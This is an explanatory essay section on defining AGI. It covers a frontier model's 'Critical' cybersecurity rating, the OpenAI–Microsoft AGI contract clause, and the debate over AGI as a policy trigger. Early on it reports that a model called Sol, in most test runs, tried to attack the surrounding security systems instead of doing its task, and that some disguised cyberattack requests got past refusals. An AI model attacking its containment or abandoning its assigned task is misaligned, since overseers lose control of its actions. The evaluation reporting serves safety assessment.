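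The rating did not prevent a release, because OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra does not refuse every such request, OpenAI adds separate software to detect misuse. In 56% of runs of another test, designed after the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, while Astra never did.

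OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, assigned the level and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Car makers, by contrast, do not award their own Euro NCAP safety ratings. OpenAI had a commercial reason to rate Astra lower, since a lower rating would have meant fewer restrictions, but it did not. However, a high rating also serves as advertising, and one honest decision is weak evidence of how the company would decide when a rival was ahead.

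Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set separate thresholds for each danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. None of the three policies depends on whether a model is an AGI.

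### Dangerous without being general

A system must be good at nearly everything to count as an AGI, so whether it qualifies depends on its weakest abilities. Its strongest abilities matter most when judging danger, because a system is dangerous if it is good enough at one harmful activity. Suppose a model scores 95 at attacking computers and 40 in each of nine other fields. Its overall score is 45.5 if the results are averaged, or 40 if only the lowest counts. Both figures are correct, but they are useless to someone responsible for a hospital's security because neither shows how good the model is at attacking computers.

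OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, but the model scored slightly below its predecessor on the paid tasks of GDPval-AA. Cybersecurity suits current training methods because a program can automatically check whether an attack worked, and there is no such check for negotiation or teaching.

A cyberattack requires several abilities at once, including reading code, planning and recovering from mistakes. A weakness in any of them could keep a model below the Critical level. But an attack may not require memory that lasts from week to week or an ear for music, and tools can make up for some missing abilities. The rating therefore has to specify the conditions of use, like any other result. OpenAI notes that its published cybersecurity results come from a version with special access and do not apply to the version ordinary customers get.

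### AGI as a term in a contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. The arrangement depended on what counted as AGI, but OpenAI's published definition, in its Charter, was broad and referred to systems that outperform humans at most paid work. Willison (2026) traces the history of the agreement's AGI clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

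In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had made an undisclosed agreement in 2023 on what would count as achieving AGI. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, the threshold would be met only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

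This definition is much easier to turn into a number than the Charter's, but the number has little to do with intelligence. A single popular product could earn $100 billion without being general, while a system that matched people at every mental task might earn far less if competitors sold something similar cheaply. The phrase "able to generate" is also somewhat vague, because the parties could disagree about profits that OpenAI had not yet made. The definition was sensible enough as a commercial term, since it let Microsoft keep its access until the early investors could expect their full return.

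The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. It did not say what definition the panel would use or who would sit on it. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, and two months later they agreed new terms:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
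|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI is winding down transfers, except what Microsoft needs to sell the models |

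OpenAI (2026) describes the payments in its announcement as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" but does not mention the AGI clause. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped the clause and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

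Microsoft had a clear financial reason for wanting the clause removed. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its product revenue, according to The Irish Times. On annual revenue of $50 billion, that would be $10 billion, and under the October terms a panel's verdict could have ended the payments. Because OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, each would have had a reason to favour tests that suited it. An independent panel could reduce that problem, but it would have had to settle questions that researchers had not, such as how many tasks count as "most".

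The change also explains why billions of dollars were not in dispute when Greg Brockman said in September that he thought AGI had arrived. A year earlier, a formal declaration that AGI had arrived could have led to a dispute over the contract.

In the lawsuit that went to trial in April 2026, Elon Musk sought a legal determination on whether OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, were approaching AGI, according to Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk’s Showdown with Sam Altman* (2026). That would require even more than the contract did, because the court would need a measure of distance from AGI as well as a threshold for it. GPT-4 is 73 points away on the AGI Score but only one level away on DeepMind's ladder, if Level 2 is the threshold.

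### AGI as a trigger for policy

Governments could also prepare measures that take effect once a system reaches AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this would be a mistake. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI Snake Oil after the release of OpenAI's o3 in 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The first bomb had clearly worked, and its use had immediate effects. They expect people to disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and businesses to take decades to reorganise their work around it, as they did with electricity.

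Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection than the lack of an agreed definition. Governments care about AGI because of its supposed effects, but those effects depend on what people let a system do, and a tester can only examine the system. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows it to run experiments on patients, which no laboratory test could settle. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people can grant or withhold. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI should not change what policymakers do. They also cite work by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and others, who argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal.

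The reaction to Astra supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the first point. People argued about definitions after its release, and nobody could point to anything like an explosion. The argument from slow adoption is less convincing for misuse. A hospital may need ten years to make good use of AI, but a criminal can use a model that writes working attacks without waiting for new regulations or retraining staff. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this is a reason to control access, as OpenAI did with Astra's cybersecurity functions. Someone would still have to detect the capability by testing for it, and the AGI label would not help them do that.

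Others object to the term "AGI" mainly because they see it as a distraction. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the term arbitrary and irrelevant to the main questions of national AI policy, and welcomes its absence from the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan.

The case for a shared threshold is strongest where governments need a long time to prepare. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind urged long-term safety planning for AGI in April 2025. A named milestone lets ministries, companies and other countries plan together and agree on what they would do before anyone knows who will benefit. The milestone doesn't have to mark a natural break. The voting age is also arbitrary, and it works because everyone can check a date of birth.

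People who want governments to prepare for advanced AI don't always rely on the concept of AGI, which has no agreed starting point. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) accepts that the concept is contested, but warns of risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It expects these risks to grow as systems become better at reasoning, more autonomous and more useful in research, rather than to begin at a single milestone. It also reports a persistent gap between the usual measures of AI progress and the capabilities that matter for national security. The Heritage Foundation's *AI* keeps the term and offers what it considers a practical definition, based on general reasoning, memory and planning. A legislature that adopted this definition would still have to choose tests and a pass mark for all three.

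A threshold for a specific danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, covers only that danger. A new model that is much more capable overall may also be able to do harm in some way that nobody thought to test, and a general measure could flag it. This is the best argument for a broad filter, such as training compute or the score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, provided that models that exceed it are then examined more closely. The filter can be crude if it is used only to select models for that examination.

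Some preparations are not aimed at a single danger. A government that expects AI to replace many office workers might want to expand unemployment insurance or retraining. The range of tasks AI can do matters here, because people who lose one kind of job can move to another only if AI is not yet good at that one too. But retraining programmes take years to set up, and workers could lose their jobs long before a system matched people at everything. The trigger for such measures would therefore have to come well before AGI, perhaps when employers in several large occupations had begun to hire fewer people. Statistics offices can measure hiring without assessing how intelligent AI systems are.
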